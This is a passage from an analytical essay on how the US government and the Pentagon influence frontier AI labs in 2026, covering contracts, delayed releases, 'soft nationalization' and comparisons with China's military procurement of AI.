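Heavily redacted contracts might not reveal such a change. The labs' employees might, since they have protested openly and leaked internal messages about military work. The objections that reached the press, from OpenAI's staff in 2024 and Google's in 2026, were mainly about how the military would use the models, and none was about a defense deadline rushing a training run.

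Senior officials also talk like customers trying to keep up with the race. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it, because that model might not have "kept up with the frontier". He thought the leader changed every month, "maybe every week", Vincent reported. A buyer who wants whichever model is ahead gives labs some reason to hurry, but so does any business willing to switch from Claude to ChatGPT.

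The evidence that commercial competition changed a lab's plans is much clearer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's safety policy had from the start committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version published on February 24, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

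Hegseth also gave Amodei his ultimatum on February 24, but the timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the change. Hegseth wanted wider rights to use Claude, and the pledge to pause training did not restrict how the military could use it. Anthropic had presumably been rewriting its policy for some time before the meeting, and it explained the change by pointing to other developers. It was still resisting the Pentagon's demands over military use when it dropped the pledge.

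The government may still affect the pace of AI development by leaving the labs to compete. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down on its own and that regulators would need to be involved. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, reported that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at the major Western labs, had asked the US government to help pace AI progress. They wanted more state direction to slow the race.

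### The government as a brake

Military work could slow a lab down, because engineers who prepare a model for a classified network have less time to work on the next model. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, and security testing kept ChatGPT off GenAI.mil for half a year. But these delays held up military versions, while the labs kept releasing models to the public.

Fear of liability or punishment could also slow the labs, though it seems more likely to affect which contracts they sign. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told GZERO Media (2026) that Pentagon pressure could make technology companies more cautious about working with the government. He warned that officials might "partially nationalize" or ruin a company that took a wrong step. A lab that avoided defense work for this reason would slow the military's adoption of AI but could keep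 training models at full speed.

The government did delay two releases in June 2026, but not through a defense contract. On June 12 Anthropic announced that it had received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials feared that hostile users could trick the models into ignoring their safeguards ("jailbreak" them). Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

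While that ban was in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, called the arrangement voluntary and said it should not become the long-term default. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company also planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the full launch.

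Government influence delayed the releases in these cases. Neither lab is known to have stopped training while it waited, so the delays may have done little to slow the underlying race. Government involvement doesn't always mean more testing. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure that US systems were secure, according to a report relayed by Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If the labs complied, they lost an outside check on their models, at least for a time.

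### One customer among many

People who see the Pentagon as an ordinary customer can cite Bowne's argument that commercial industry funds AI and develops it for civilian uses. They can add that even the maximum value of a prototype agreement would be a tiny share of most labs' revenue.

Lockheed Martin depends heavily on the government. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* reports that the company earns 92.5 percent of its revenue from government contracts and took about 50 years to reach that position. Dubach expects AI labs to become defense contractors faster. But to depend on the government as much as Lockheed does, they would have to lose most of their civilian customers or sell the government far more than they do now.

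This view fits Llama and GenAI.mil well, but the break with Anthropic is very hard to explain this way, because an ordinary customer has no power over a supplier's other customers. A defender could reply that Anthropic grew rapidly anyway. That supports the view well on who finances training but less well on conditions of use, because the next lab must still consider what might happen to it if it refuses.

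### Control without ownership

Writers on "soft nationalization" think that authority over a lab matters more than ownership of it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a gradual process in which the government first demands to see what labs are building, through reports and model evaluations. It then requires its consent for some releases. Later it brings the labs into classified development, gives them priority access to chips and power, and comes to depend on them as it depends on weapons makers. Officials would seize a lab only if all this failed or a crisis struck. On this account, the process has already begun, and the dispute over Fable 5 was its first real test because officials held back a model that its developer considered ready.

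Other evidence supports this view. Senior officials have reportedly discussed buying stakes in major AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea of giving the government shares, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

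Some people want the government to go much further. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted that year that the government would draw the leading labs into a single project, perhaps through defense contracts. In such a project, public money and official goals would drive the training itself, which no existing contract is known to do. According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, RAND, a research organization that advises the government, recommends keeping several options open because nobody knows which path to superintelligence would be best.

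Meta is the hardest case for the soft-nationalization view to explain. It stayed out of both the prototype and the classified agreements, was slow to let federal officials evaluate its models, and suffered no known penalty. The term "soft nationalization" may also be too broad. Drug companies cannot sell a new medicine in the United States without official approval, yet few people would call their industry nationalized.

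Unlike AI labs, drug companies work under published rules and can appeal. Trump's June executive order explicitly rejects mandatory licensing of AI models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. But Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, has argued that the country now has an "informal" licensing system with "no consistent rules", as Roytburg and Nolan reported. His complaint is more precise than the charge of nationalization, and the events of June support it.

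### Labs that steer the state

A government that doesn't fully understand a technology depends on the companies that make it for advice. Under the prototype agreements, all four labs comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and forecast the dangers of their next models, which Heidy Khlaaf considers a conflict of interest. Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China, according to The Cairo Review. An agency that plans such operations with a lab's engineers may start to see its problems as ones the lab's products can solve.

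The labs have also helped write the rules for their own releases. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it hoped would become the basis for industry-wide rules. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for releases. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the big labs had seen the framework, but officials had largely left out open-source developers. This lets large labs plan their releases around rules that some smaller competitors have not read.

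The break with Anthropic also fits this view poorly. Anthropic supplied the only model on the Pentagon's most sensitive networks and warned for months about the model's weaknesses, yet it could not keep two limits in its contract. Officials listened to the company because of its expertise, but they made the decision.

The labs' influence may also produce results they don't want. The Cairo Review points out that when lab leaders describe advanced AI as a possible weapon or a danger to civilization, they strengthen the argument for government control of it. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because it considered general release too risky, which made it harder to argue that officials should have no say over who gets such models.

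### The case for elected direction

Some supporters of the Pentagon think it should have the final say, regardless of who has it now. Thayer argues that a company should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", and that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people".

This argument is persuasive for military operations. It applies less to what a lab should train, because most of a general model's users are civilians and the Pentagon has no special claim to speak for them. Someone who wants elected government to direct AI development needs a further reason, such as the danger a model poses to people who never chose to use it. That reason would support public safety rules for every lab at least as well as more Pentagon control.

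The 2026 classified agreements are the hardest case for anyone who relies on accountability, because voters cannot judge terms they have never seen. Thayer accepts one important limit, that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, but courts can review only the disputes brought to them. The democratic argument therefore supports publishing more of these contracts, or having Congress write their main terms, as well as deferring to elected leaders on how to fight.

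### China's military as a customer

China's military also buys AI from private companies. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutions with defense ties made up 11 of the top 15 contract winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

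The PLA's requests resemble the Pentagon's prototype agreements in some ways. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 of them in *China's Military AI Wish List* and found that budgets were mostly small and deadlines mostly short, often three to six months. The requests were very specific, probably because the PLA wanted to attract commercial suppliers that had not worked with it before. The requests did not include major weapons, and the researchers could not see classified documents.

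Military contracts can go to companies that don't train leading models. Private firms won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so contractors can adapt the models, as Scale AI adapted Llama. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI labs are deeply involved in military work. If that is right, the American labs have closer direct ties to their country's military than the Chinese labs do, though secrecy in China makes the comparison uncertain.

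The Chinese state has far more power than the US government to give AI labs orders. It can direct a lab through Communist Party channels, security reviews, model registration and access to state computing, and a lab has little hope of beating it in court. But a lab under heavy state control might lose its best researchers and fall behind, so officials usually steer companies without taking them over.

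Washington came closer to that kind of power in February 2026, when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. He also threatened the supply-chain designation, which, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, rested on laws meant for foreign threats such as the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. But Anthropic could refuse in public, sue the government and win part of its case, which a Chinese lab that defied the PLA could not expect to do.

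The dispute may also have worsened the US-China rivalry. Georgetown researchers think that slow purchasing and conflicts with companies like Anthropic are weakening the American position, according to The Decoder. Chinese analysts cite the dispute and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security, while many American analysts assume that Beijing already controls its labs. Officials in each country who believe this about the other have a reason to tighten control over their own labs.
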